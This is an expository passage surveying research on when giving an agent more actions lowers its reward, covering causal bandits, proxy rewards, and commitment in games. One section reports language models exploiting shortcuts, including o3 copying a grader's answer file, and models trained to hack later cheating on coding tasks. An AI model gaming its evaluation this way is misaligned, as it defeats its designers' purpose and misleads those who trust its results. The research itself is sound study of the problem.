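This argument works because no hidden confounder links $X_1$ to the reward. When one does, not intervening can be the best policy. In an example from Lee and Bareinboim, a hidden coin toss $U$ affects both $Z$ and the reward $Y$, with $Z \leftarrow 1 - U$, $X \leftarrow Z$ and $Y \leftarrow X \oplus U$. If the agent doesn't intervene, $X$ always differs from $U$, so the reward is always 1. If the agent sets $X$ or $Z$ to any value, the average reward falls to 0.5.

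Lee and Bareinboim prove that if no unobserved confounder links the reward to any of its ancestors (the variables with a directed path to it), the only possibly-optimal set consists of all the reward's direct causes. An agent that also sets everything further upstream wastes effort, but its best attainable reward stays the same. So in their setting, an agent loses reward by intervening on too many variables only if something hidden affects both the reward and a variable upstream of it.

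### The territory and its border

To find the possibly-optimal sets in any diagram, Lee and Bareinboim first build a territory of unobserved confounders around the reward. They start with the reward alone and ignore any variable that has no directed path to it. They then add every variable that shares an unobserved confounder with a member of the territory, followed by every variable downstream of a member, and repeat both steps until there is nothing left to add. The border is the set of variables outside the territory that have arrows into it.

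The same procedure also works after an intervention. Cut the arrows into the variables that the agent would set, including two-headed ones, and draw the territory again. A minimal set is possibly optimal exactly when the resulting border is that same set. In the cipher's diagram there are four sets to check:

| Variables set | Territory | Border | Possibly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $Y$, $X_2$ | $X_1$ | No |
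| $X_1$ | $Y$, $X_2$ | $X_1$ | Yes |
| $X_2$ | $Y$ | $X_2$ | Yes |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $Y$ | $X_2$ | No |

With no intervention, the territory includes $X_2$ because $X_2$ shares the key with $Y$, so $X_1$ is on the border. Setting $X_2$ cuts its link to the key, and the territory then shrinks to just the reward.

In larger diagrams, the territory can extend far beyond the reward. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the agent sets $B$. The reward shares a confounder with $C$, $C$ affects $E$, and $E$ shares a confounder with $F$, so $C$, $E$ and $F$ all join the territory. The border then contains only $D$. Since the border differs from the set the agent started with, $B$ is not worth setting. Setting $D$ to its best value is at least as good as setting $B$ in every environment that fits the diagram.

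The agent should set the border variables because no hidden confounder crosses the border. By the same averaging argument as before, fixing these variables at their best values can't be worse than letting them vary. The agent should leave the variables inside the territory alone because they may be coordinated through their hidden causes, as encryption and decryption are through the key. In their proof, Lee and Bareinboim construct an environment with this kind of coordination, where setting any variable inside the territory lowers the reward.

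"Possibly optimal" is a weak description because it requires only one suitable environment. Most of these examples use exclusive-or equations, in which a hard intervention destroys all the relevant information. In a real system, the old mechanism may carry only a little useful information, and taking it over would then reduce the agent's reward only slightly. Designers cannot learn from the theorems how often the loss is large.

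### The cost of a longer search

If its designer lets it leave variables alone, an agent can avoid having to choose a poor option, but it has more options to try. With $k$ binary variables, an agent that must set every variable has $2^k$ options. If it may leave any variable alone, each one has three possibilities (0, 1 and untouched), so the agent has $3^k$ options. That is 59,049 instead of 1,024 for 10 variables, and about 3.5 billion instead of about 1 million for 20.

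The diagram can shorten the search. In the cipher example, an exhaustive search covers nine options. Considering only the minimal sets leaves five, and considering only the minimal sets that are possibly optimal leaves four.

Bareinboim and colleagues measured the benefit in a simulation with a larger diagram. $B$ affects $C$, $C$ affects $D$ and $E$, and $D$ and $E$ affect the reward. $A$ also affects $E$, and hidden confounders link $A$ and $B$ to the reward. The agent could set $B$, $D$ and $E$ in any combination. All the agents used the upper confidence bound method, which picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward and so keeps testing options whose rewards are uncertain. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the averages below come from 2,000 simulations.

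| Options the agent considered | Mean total regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination (brute force) | 655.96 | 69.68 |
| Minimal sets only | 467.19 | 66.85 |
| Possibly-optimal sets only | 358.86 | 63.11 |
| Possibly-optimal sets, with data shared between options | 280.80 | 60.83 |

Of the eight subsets of $B$, $D$ and $E$, seven are minimal and six are possibly optimal. If each variable has two values, the first agent has 27 settings to choose from across all eight subsets, the second has 19 across the minimal ones, and the third has 15 across the possibly optimal ones. Regret fell roughly in line with the number of wrong settings each agent had to rule out.

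Sharing data lowered it again. The way $D$ responds to $C$ is the same whether the agent sets $B$, sets $E$ or does nothing, so the agent can pool what it learns from all these rounds. This lets it improve its estimate for an option it has rarely tried while playing more rewarding ones.

In *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables*, Lee and Bareinboim (2019) developed this kind of data sharing and extended the method to variables that the agent can't set. They remove such a variable from the diagram but keep its effects, for example by drawing a direct arrow between two variables it used to connect. The method shows how the usefulness of setting one variable depends on which others the agent can set. In the earlier example, $Z$ affects $X$, $X$ affects the reward, and a hidden coin toss affects both $Z$ and the reward. If the agent can set only $Z$, the possibly-optimal choices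 are to set $Z$ or do nothing. Once it can also set $X$, setting $Z$ is no longer worthwhile, and the possibly-optimal choices are to set $X$ or do nothing.

The search is also shorter if the agent can assume something about the equations. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, studied soft interventions where every variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise. Each of $N$ variables has two possible mechanisms, its usual one and an altered one, which gives $2^N$ combinations. Their algorithms have a regret bound over $T$ rounds that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

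$$d^{\,L + \frac{1}{2}} \sqrt{NT},$$

where $d$ is the largest number of connections any variable has and $L$ is the length of the longest causal path. The factor $2^N$ has gone, because the agent can learn the mechanisms separately and calculate what a combination would do. Long causal chains remain expensive, however. With $d = 3$ and $L = 4$, the factor in front of the square root is already about 140.

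### Choosing what to observe

So far the agent has set variables without observing anything first. The right observations sometimes make up for the information that an intervention destroys. In *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020), Lee and Bareinboim let the agent choose its policy scope, meaning which variables to set and which observations to use for each. They call the resulting policies mixed policies.

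Their main example has two variables that the agent can set, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a variable $C$ that it can observe:

$$X_1 \leftarrow U_1 \oplus \varepsilon, \qquad C \leftarrow U_1, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow U_2 \oplus X_1 \oplus C,$$

$$Y \leftarrow \bigl(1 - (X_2 \oplus U_2)\bigr) \lor C.$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are hidden fair coin tosses, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that equals 1 with probability 0.2. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so the reward is 1 if $X_2$ matches $U_2$ or if $C$ is 1.

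If the agent does nothing, $X_1$ differs from $C$ only when the noise is 1, so $X_2$ equals $U_2 \oplus \varepsilon$. The reward is 0 only when the noise is 1 and $C$ is 0, which has probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The expected reward is therefore 0.9.

A standard agent would observe $C$ and set both variables. But neither $C$ nor $X_1$ contains any information about $U_2$, so any value the agent gives $X_2$ will match $U_2$ only half the time. The reward is 0 when $X_2$ doesn't match $U_2$ and $C$ is 0, which happens with probability 0.25. An agent that controls both variables and uses every available observation therefore earns 0.75 on average, less than it would earn by doing nothing.

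One optimal policy sets $X_1$ equal to $C$ and leaves $X_2$ alone. This removes the noise, so the natural mechanism makes $X_2$ match $U_2$ every time and the expected reward is 1. Always setting $X_1$ to 0 would also earn 1 here, because the reward is guaranteed whenever $C$ is 1. If the reward depended only on whether $X_2$ matched $U_2$, always setting $X_1$ to 0 would earn 0.5, while copying $C$ would still earn 1.

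The example allows 15 policy scopes. Only two are both free of redundancy and possibly optimal: setting $X_1$ after observing $C$, and setting $X_2$ after observing $C$. Bareinboim and colleagues compared agents in this environment over 100 simulations. An agent limited to those two scopes had an average total regret of 49.60. An agent that excluded only the redundant scopes had 195.03. An agent that tried all 15 had 1,134.84, because it was slow to find the best policy, though it did find it. The agent that always set both variables had 3,198.42, and its regret kept growing because the best policy was not among its options.

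An observation can be redundant even if it would change what the agent does. Suppose two decisions both depend on the same random signal, which affects the reward only through them. Some value of the signal leads to the highest expected reward, so the agent can always make both decisions as if it had seen that value and ignore the real signal. Lee and Bareinboim turned this idea into a graphical test, but the test doesn't detect every case. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, finding a complete way to identify the scopes worth trying when observations are allowed is an open problem. *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) applies the same framework to a learner that picks a policy scope and a policy in every round.

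### Taking control without losing information

In the definition of the value of control, the wizard can choose any rule that uses the old rule's inputs, which in the cipher include the key. For an agent that controls neither variable and earns 0.5, the value of control of $X_2$ is 0.5, because the wizard could encrypt the message 1 with the real key. An agent that can set $X_2$ only to a constant gains nothing by doing so. For an agent that already sets $X_1$ and earns 1, the value of control of $X_2$ is zero, because the wizard can keep the old equation. Forcing this agent to set $X_2$ would take away its old policy, so the inclusion principle would not apply, and its expected reward would fall by 0.5.

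Better observations can reduce the loss. Suppose the agent must write the encrypted message but has a sensor that reads the key correctly with probability $q$. If it encrypts the message 1 with the sensor's reading, the recipient reads 1 whenever the reading is right, so the expected reward is $q$. Taking over $X_2$ therefore lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1 if the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, and not at all if the sensor is perfect.

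If the agent has no sensor, it may be able to observe what the old mechanism was about to do before overriding it. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest casino. Its slot machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, which together determine which machine the gambler is inclined to play. The casino makes that machine pay out less often. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time. When state inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, the gamblers win 30 per cent of the time, the legal minimum.

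A standard learning algorithm does no better than the inspectors, because both machines pay out 30 per cent of the time on average to someone who ignores inclinations. But a gambler who notices which machine they are inclined to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45 per cent of the time. The inclination carries information about two things the gambler isn't aware of. Random assignment discards that information, but a gambler who notices the inclination can use it and still choose freely. An AI system that takes over decisions from people could do something similar by asking them what they would have chosen.

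These results give an agent a reason to avoid setting some variables, but not to give up the ability to set them. Suppose the agent in the two-variable example will learn whether its reward is $X_2 \oplus U_2$ or $X_2 + U_2$ before it acts, and the two are equally likely. If it can set only $X_1$ or only $X_2$, it earns 1 on average. If it can choose which to set, it earns 1 in one case and 1.5 in the other, for an average of 1.25. An agent that has to find out which reward applies by trial and error gains less, and if it has only a few rounds, it may do better without the extra options.

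### Single interventions and several objectives

Real decision-makers often can't set many variables at once. In *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that may intervene on only one variable but can first observe everything upstream of it. For example, a railway controller might hold one train at a station after seeing which other trains are late. They assume no unobserved confounders, so the agent can see everything relevant that the rule that previously set the variable responded to, and no information is lost when the agent takes over.

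An agent that can intervene on only one variable still has a difficult choice, because if the reward has two direct causes, setting a common cause that moves both may be more useful than setting one of them. Simoes and colleagues prove that the variables worth testing are the reward's direct causes and any variable with paths to two different direct causes, where the paths share only their starting point. Other variables can affect the reward only through one of these, so the agent can always do at least as well by setting that one instead.

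Their algorithm finds the set in time proportional to the size of the diagram. In random diagrams with 500 variables, it kept 17 per cent of the reward's ancestors when variables had two connections on average and 77 per cent when they had eleven. For some of the largest diagrams of real systems, which tend to have few connections per variable, it kept less than 10 per cent. In tests on four standard networks, a learning agent that considered only the variables it kept found good ones sooner and had lower regret.

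When there are several objectives, there may be no single best intervention. An intervention is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Multi-Objective Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Bhatija, Zuercher and colleagues, 2025) extended the territory and border to this case by starting the territory from all the rewards together. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) showed that the extended test accepts some sets that can never be optimal.

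In one of their counterexamples, $X_1$ shares a hidden confounder with the first reward, while $X_3$ lies downstream of $X_1$ and affects only the second reward. The 2025 method adds $X_3$ to the territory, as it does everything downstream of $X_1$, and so counts doing nothing as possibly optimal. Yet setting $X_3$ to its best value never lowers the second reward and doesn't affect the first. Elahi and colleagues give a corrected procedure that treats each reward's confounders separately, and prove that it finds exactly the sets that can be Pareto-optimal.

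They also found that comparing options in pairs is not enough to rule out the bad ones, because an agent can choose between interventions at random. In one environment, setting a variable to 0 gives expected rewards of 0 and 1 on the two objectives, setting it to 1 gives 0.5 and 0, and leaving it alone gives 0.25 and 0.25. Neither setting beats leaving it alone on both objectives, but an agent that sets the variable to 0 a third of the time and to 1 otherwise gets about 0.33 on each. In 50 runs of 25,000 rounds, an algorithm that checked for such mixtures always discarded the option of leaving the variable alone and had an average regret of 359.47. A version that compared only pairs never discarded it and had an average regret of 694.45.

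An agent may also need to mix interventions when one objective is a constraint, such as a minimum average level of safety. If one intervention earns 1 for performance and 0 for safety, and another earns the reverse, an agent that must average at least 0.5 for safety does best by alternating between them. Elahi and colleagues' algorithm for this case guarantees that the average violation per round shrinks towards zero over time. It can still break the constraint while learning, which would be unacceptable where a single violation does serious harm.

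Most of these methods assume that the agent knows the causal diagram. Observational data alone often can't determine it, because different diagrams can imply the same statistical independences. *Structural Causal Bandits under Markov Equivalence*, by Park, Arditi and colleagues, extends the approach to an agent that knows only which group of such diagrams contains the true one. For a single intervention without hidden confounders, Simoes and colleagues suggest running their algorithm on every candidate diagram and testing each variable that any run selects. The agent then tests more variables than if it knew the true diagram, but it doesn't miss the best one if the true diagram is among the candidates.

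## When more actions raise the agent's reward and harm its designer

The inclusion principle applies only to the reward that an agent learns from. If that reward is a proxy, such as clicks in place of user satisfaction, a new action can raise the highest reward the agent can earn and still be bad by the designer's measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

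### A higher score and a worse result

Suppose a camera scores a household robot on how tidy a room looks. At first the robot can only stack the owner's belongings in a corner or put them on shelves. Then the owner gives it access to the rubbish chute.

| Action | Proxy reward | True value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stack belongings in a corner | 5 | 5 |
| Put belongings on shelves | 6 | 6 |
| Throw belongings down the chute (new) | 10 | −20 |

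The robot now chooses the chute instead of the shelves, which raises its proxy reward from 6 to 10 but lowers the value to the owner from 6 to −20.

Let $\tilde{J}$ be the expected proxy reward and $J$ the expected true reward. Let $\pi$ be the agent's choice from the old set of policies and $\pi'$ its choice from the larger set. If the agent always finds the best proxy score, then, leaving ties aside, new actions harm the designer exactly when

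$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

A new action therefore harms the designer only if it has the highest proxy reward and a lower true value than the action it replaces. An action with a proxy reward of 4 and a true value of −1,000 would do no harm once the robot had finished learning, although the robot might try it a few times before then.

A small change in the proxy reward can also cause a large loss. If the chute had a proxy reward of 5.9, the robot would keep using the shelves. At 6.1, it would switch to the chute, and the owner would lose 26 points of value.

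A larger action space makes it more likely that at least one action exploits a flaw in the proxy. If each action independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, an agent with 10 actions has a 1 per cent chance of having at least one such action, and an agent with 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance. The number of possible plans grows faster than the number of actions, since an agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of three steps has 1,000 plans. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), a philosophy paper, argues that even with an accurate proxy, an agent in a complex enough action space may settle on a solution that no small change would improve but that is grossly at odds with the true objective.

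### Proxies that no policy can exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that it is almost impossible to find a proxy that is safe whatever the agent can do. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and as unhackable otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. The result depends on what the robot can do.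 If its battery lasted for only one room, the attic-only proxy would be unhackable too, because no available policy would be worth more than cleaning the attic.

Adding policies can make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, but never the reverse, because any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders are still in the larger set. The largest set that Skalse and colleagues consider in detail contains all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities. They prove that on this set a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Their abstract mentions only the constant case.

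Random choice matters because two rewards can agree about every single action and still disagree about mixtures. Suppose an agent has three actions:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always poor | 0 | 0 |
| Always fair | 5 | 9 |
| Always good | 10 | 10 |
| Good 60 per cent of the time, otherwise poor | 6 | 6 |

Both rewards rank the three actions in the same order. But the mixture scores higher than "always fair" on the proxy (6 to 5) and lower on the true reward (6 to 9).

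The general proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Start from a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes to those probabilities can move the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows. For each reward, the visit counts that give the same value as the starting policy form a flat surface. If the two rewards have different surfaces, the surfaces cross, and in the wedge between them are policies that are better by one reward and worse by the other. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface. Because the sum is linear, the two rewards then rank all policies identically, not just those near the starting point.

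The problem remains even if we ignore bad policies. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of policies whose reward is within any fixed distance of the best. They also prove it for the set of policies that are nearly deterministic.

For any true reward, however, and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids constant rewards, produces one. Two policies must tie before their order reverses. The reward at the first tie is the proxy, because it gives equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The set of all deterministic policies is finite in this setting, so it always allows such a proxy.

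However, the safe proxy may be hardly any simpler than the true reward. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. A proxy that simplified the true reward could give two of the policies equal value, but if it gave three equal value, it always gave all four equal value.

They conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or limiting optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards altogether. The finite result only partly supports this, because it guarantees that some safe proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is safe. Removing policies can also make the outcome worse. Suppose the tidying robot could also call a professional cleaner, with a proxy reward of 12 and a true value of 15. It would then call the cleaner instead of using the chute. If the owner took away the telephone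 but left the chute open, the robot would use the chute, and the true value would fall from 15 to −20.

Limiting the policy set also requires knowing which policies it contains. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, although its designers expected it to generate its own. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly recounted by the researchers involved. In some, the system broke out of the intended limits of its training environment in ways its developers had thought impossible.

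Hackability is a strict standard, so a hackable proxy may do no harm. In the three-action example, an agent that maximises the proxy always takes the good action, which is also best for the designer. The definition even counts cases where a policy with a low proxy reward has a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so a dishwashing score that gives no credit for doing so poses little danger.

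### What the objective leaves out

Many proxies fail because they omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources, and an agent whose proxy includes only some of them.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue $a$, the quality of engagement $b$, the diversity of content $c$ and the well-being of the community $d$. Total value is $a + b + c + d$, and limited attention imposes the constraint $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \le 100$. The proxy counts only $a + b$, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose that the service starts with low revenue and engagement, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Moving attention steadily towards the proxy then gives:

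| Stage | $a$ and $b$ (each) | $c$ and $d$ (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because revenue and engagement are scarce and increasing them reduces diversity and well-being only slightly. After the halfway point, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the service ends up worse than it began.

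Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy is at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the designer's utility eventually falls below any chosen level. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the agent must be unable to keep changing the world in any one direction forever while holding the designer's utility above a fixed level. The second condition holds, for example, when each attribute adds less utility per unit of resources as its amount grows. The recommendation example has a floor at zero, which limits the loss.

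The harm comes from the agent's control over the attributes that the proxy omits. If the service couldn't change diversity or well-being, it would have no attention to reallocate, and total value would stay at 16, which is safe but useless. If some attention were unused, the agent could raise revenue and engagement without reducing anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes stay fixed, a suitable proxy gains exactly as much as the true utility does. Impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings, are meant to approximate this condition.

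Alternatively, people can let the agent control many variables and change its objective over time. In the example, they would stop at the halfway point, where total value is highest. For an agent that doesn't waste resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly changing the proxy objective can guarantee improvement, provided that the agent changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond.

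Giving an agent more tools may add attributes faster than designers can check them. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality and that some fraction $\alpha$ of pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent uses one tool's output correctly in the next. With $T$ tools, the number of aspects is at least

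$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

If quality has one aspect for each tool and one for each pair of tools, 5 tools create 15 aspects and 50 tools create 1,275. A designer who can run three checks per tool would cover all the aspects with 5 tools, but only 12 per cent with 50. Wang and Huang prove that the share of aspects covered tends to zero as tools are added if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They predict that the same model will do worse on unchecked aspects when it has more tools.

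Counting aspects may be a poor way to estimate harm, because some interactions matter far more than others and one test of the finished product can catch mistakes in many of them. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But a single score would be a perfect reward if it depended correctly on everything the designer values. Such a score is hard to build, and more tools probably make it harder, but the theorem doesn't determine how much harder.

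### Finer control in a traffic simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens as agents get better at pursuing flawed proxies. They trained agents on nine combinations of environment and proxy, mostly varying the size of the neural network. They describe an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which depends on its action space as well as its network, training time and observations.

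| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
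| Covid policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway moved faster and average speed rose. But the people in the stopped cars never got to work, and the average commute became much longer.

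Pan and colleagues varied the action space only in the traffic environment, where they kept the size of the agent's neural network fixed. They rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gave finer control. Rounding to multiples of 0.5 leaves 5 possible accelerations between −1 and 1, while rounding to multiples of 0.1 leaves 21, including those 5. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

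This differs from the rubbish chute, where the proxy reward rose. Here the agent seems to have moved between policies that scored about the same on the proxy but had different true values. Pan and colleagues report the result as a graph for a single environment, so it is evidence that finer control can do harm, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

They also found that reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases. Checking a proxy against existing behaviour can therefore mislead a designer, as in the tidying example, where the two measures agree perfectly until the chute opens.

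### Taking an action away

A later experiment removed an action that agents were abusing. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a model, which takes images and text as input, to navigate a simulated set of screens by clicking icons. The agent could "click" to move to another screen or choose "complete" to declare that it had finished. In one form of training, the agent acted over many turns, and its reward depended mainly on the last turn.

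Some agents learned to choose "complete" too early. Their outputs became much shorter and their reward rose quickly, but they weren't learning to find the right screen. When the researchers kept mostly "click" actions, output length stayed stable and the reward rose gradually as the agent learned to navigate.

This is direct evidence that a smaller action space can reduce reward hacking, but the comparison covers one loophole and the paper shows it only as training curves. Removing "complete" worked because the action was not essential to the skill the researchers wanted to teach, but an agent doing real work has to decide when it has finished. A reward that reliably distinguished real completion from early stopping would have closed the loophole without removing the action.

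### Language models with tools

Tools such as web browsers and code interpreters greatly expand what a language model can do. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on agents that search for information, notes that these tools let a model influence the sources that later determine its reward. It calls the resulting failures "tool-call hacking".

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models, the newest from late 2025, on tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. Every model had the same tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, and the ability to read and write files. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

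Thaman then changed what the models could reach or get away with, while leaving them the same tools.

| Change to the environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that change with each task | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Stricter grading, with protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

At least in this benchmark, closing off the shortcuts barely reduced the models' useful work. With all four changes, they completed 82.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 83.2 per cent before, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

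In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, it found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder holding that file, the model did the work properly. It still had every tool, but its policy scope was smaller because it could no longer observe the answers.

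Agents can also exploit the same options more often when tasks get harder. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts, which raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second rise is too small to be conclusive on its own. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models in text games, and hacking also increased with difficulty for most models and games. A designer therefore can't judge how dangerous an action space is from easy tasks alone.

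Neither study varied the number of tools, so neither tested Wang and Huang's prediction. Removing tools after training may be too late to prevent cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained two models with tools in environments that rewarded hacking. Both models then cheated on coding problems even without tools, which they had rarely done before. Ordinary coding training did not have the same effect. On one set of problems that a model can pass only by cheating, one model cheated 0.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 52 per cent after training that rewarded hacking. The other model's rates were 6.4 and 13 per cent.

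## When other agents respond to a wider set of actions

Extra actions can also hurt an agent because others know about them and change their own behaviour.

### The trust game

A partner decides whether to trust an agent with a joint project. If the partner stays away, both get 1. If the partner trusts the agent, the agent's only possible action is to share the proceeds, and both get 2. The partner therefore trusts it. Then the agent gains a second action, "grab", which gives the agent 3 and leaves a trusting partner with nothing.

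| | Agent shares | Agent grabs (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner trusts | 2 each | 3 for the agent, 0 for the partner |
| Partner stays away | 1 each | 1 each |

If the partner trusts the agent, the agent does best by grabbing. The partner can predict this, so it stays away and both get 1. The new action therefore halves the agent's reward, even though the agent never gets to use it.

Of the four conditions for applying the inclusion principle, only the last one fails here, that nobody else reacts to the change. Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the agent's reward when it follows policy $\pi$ and the partner follows $\sigma$. For any fixed $\sigma$ the principle holds, and with a partner who always trusts, the agent's best result would rise from 2 to 3. But the partner's policy depends on what the agent can do, so the actual comparison is

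$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J\big(\pi, \sigma(\Pi)\big) = 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi'} J\big(\pi, \sigma(\Pi')\big) = 1.$$

An agent that would never grab can lose in the same way. If the partner thinks the agent will grab with probability $p$, trusting it is worth $2(1-p)$ on average, so the partner stays away whenever $p$ is above one half. But if the partner doesn't know about the new action, the agent gets 3.

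### Giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people gain by limiting what they can do. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) credits him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options".

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic works only if the seller can see that the bet is binding. It also fails if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet or has already made a similar commitment to $19,000.

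The buyer gains at the seller's expense, but in the trust game a commitment would help both sides. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a corporation that could not be sued. If the partner could sue the agent for more than 1 after a grab, the agent would get less by grabbing than by sharing. The partner could then trust the agent to share, and the agent would never have to pay damages.

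Such promises are not always possible. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would promise not to go to the police, but neither can make the promise binding. The prisoner's ability to inform prevents the release, just as the agent's ability to grab prevents the partner from trusting it. Repeated dealings can replace a formal promise. Suppose the trust game repeats indefinitely and the partner never trusts the agent again after a grab. Sharing every time is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$ to the agent, and grabbing at once is worth $3 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so sharing is at least as good when $\gamma$ is one half or more.

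*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses the term "disarmament" for announcing before a game that one will not take certain actions. It considers when disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that is sure to leave no player worse off. Deciding whether a game allows any such disarmament is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Giving up an option can also be a mistake if the other player keeps it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. *Changing the Game* (2026) shows that if an institution removes defection from both players' options, mutual cooperation is the only outcome left. But suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If only one player gave up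 defection, the other would still defect, and the first player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

Committing is itself an extra action. If the agent in the trust game could destroy its ability to grab while the partner watched, it would do so, and its reward would rise from 1 to 2. Being able to commit can also hurt an agent. Schelling notes that a secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which is a nuisance to a voter who wants to sell their vote but protects one who fears coercion.

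### Why single-agent incentive tests can fail

The diagram tests for incentives treat everyone except the agent as part of the environment. If a diagram of the trust game fixes the partner's rule at "trust", access to the grab action appears to be worth 1 to the agent. It is actually worth −1, because the partner's rule changes when the agent gains the action.

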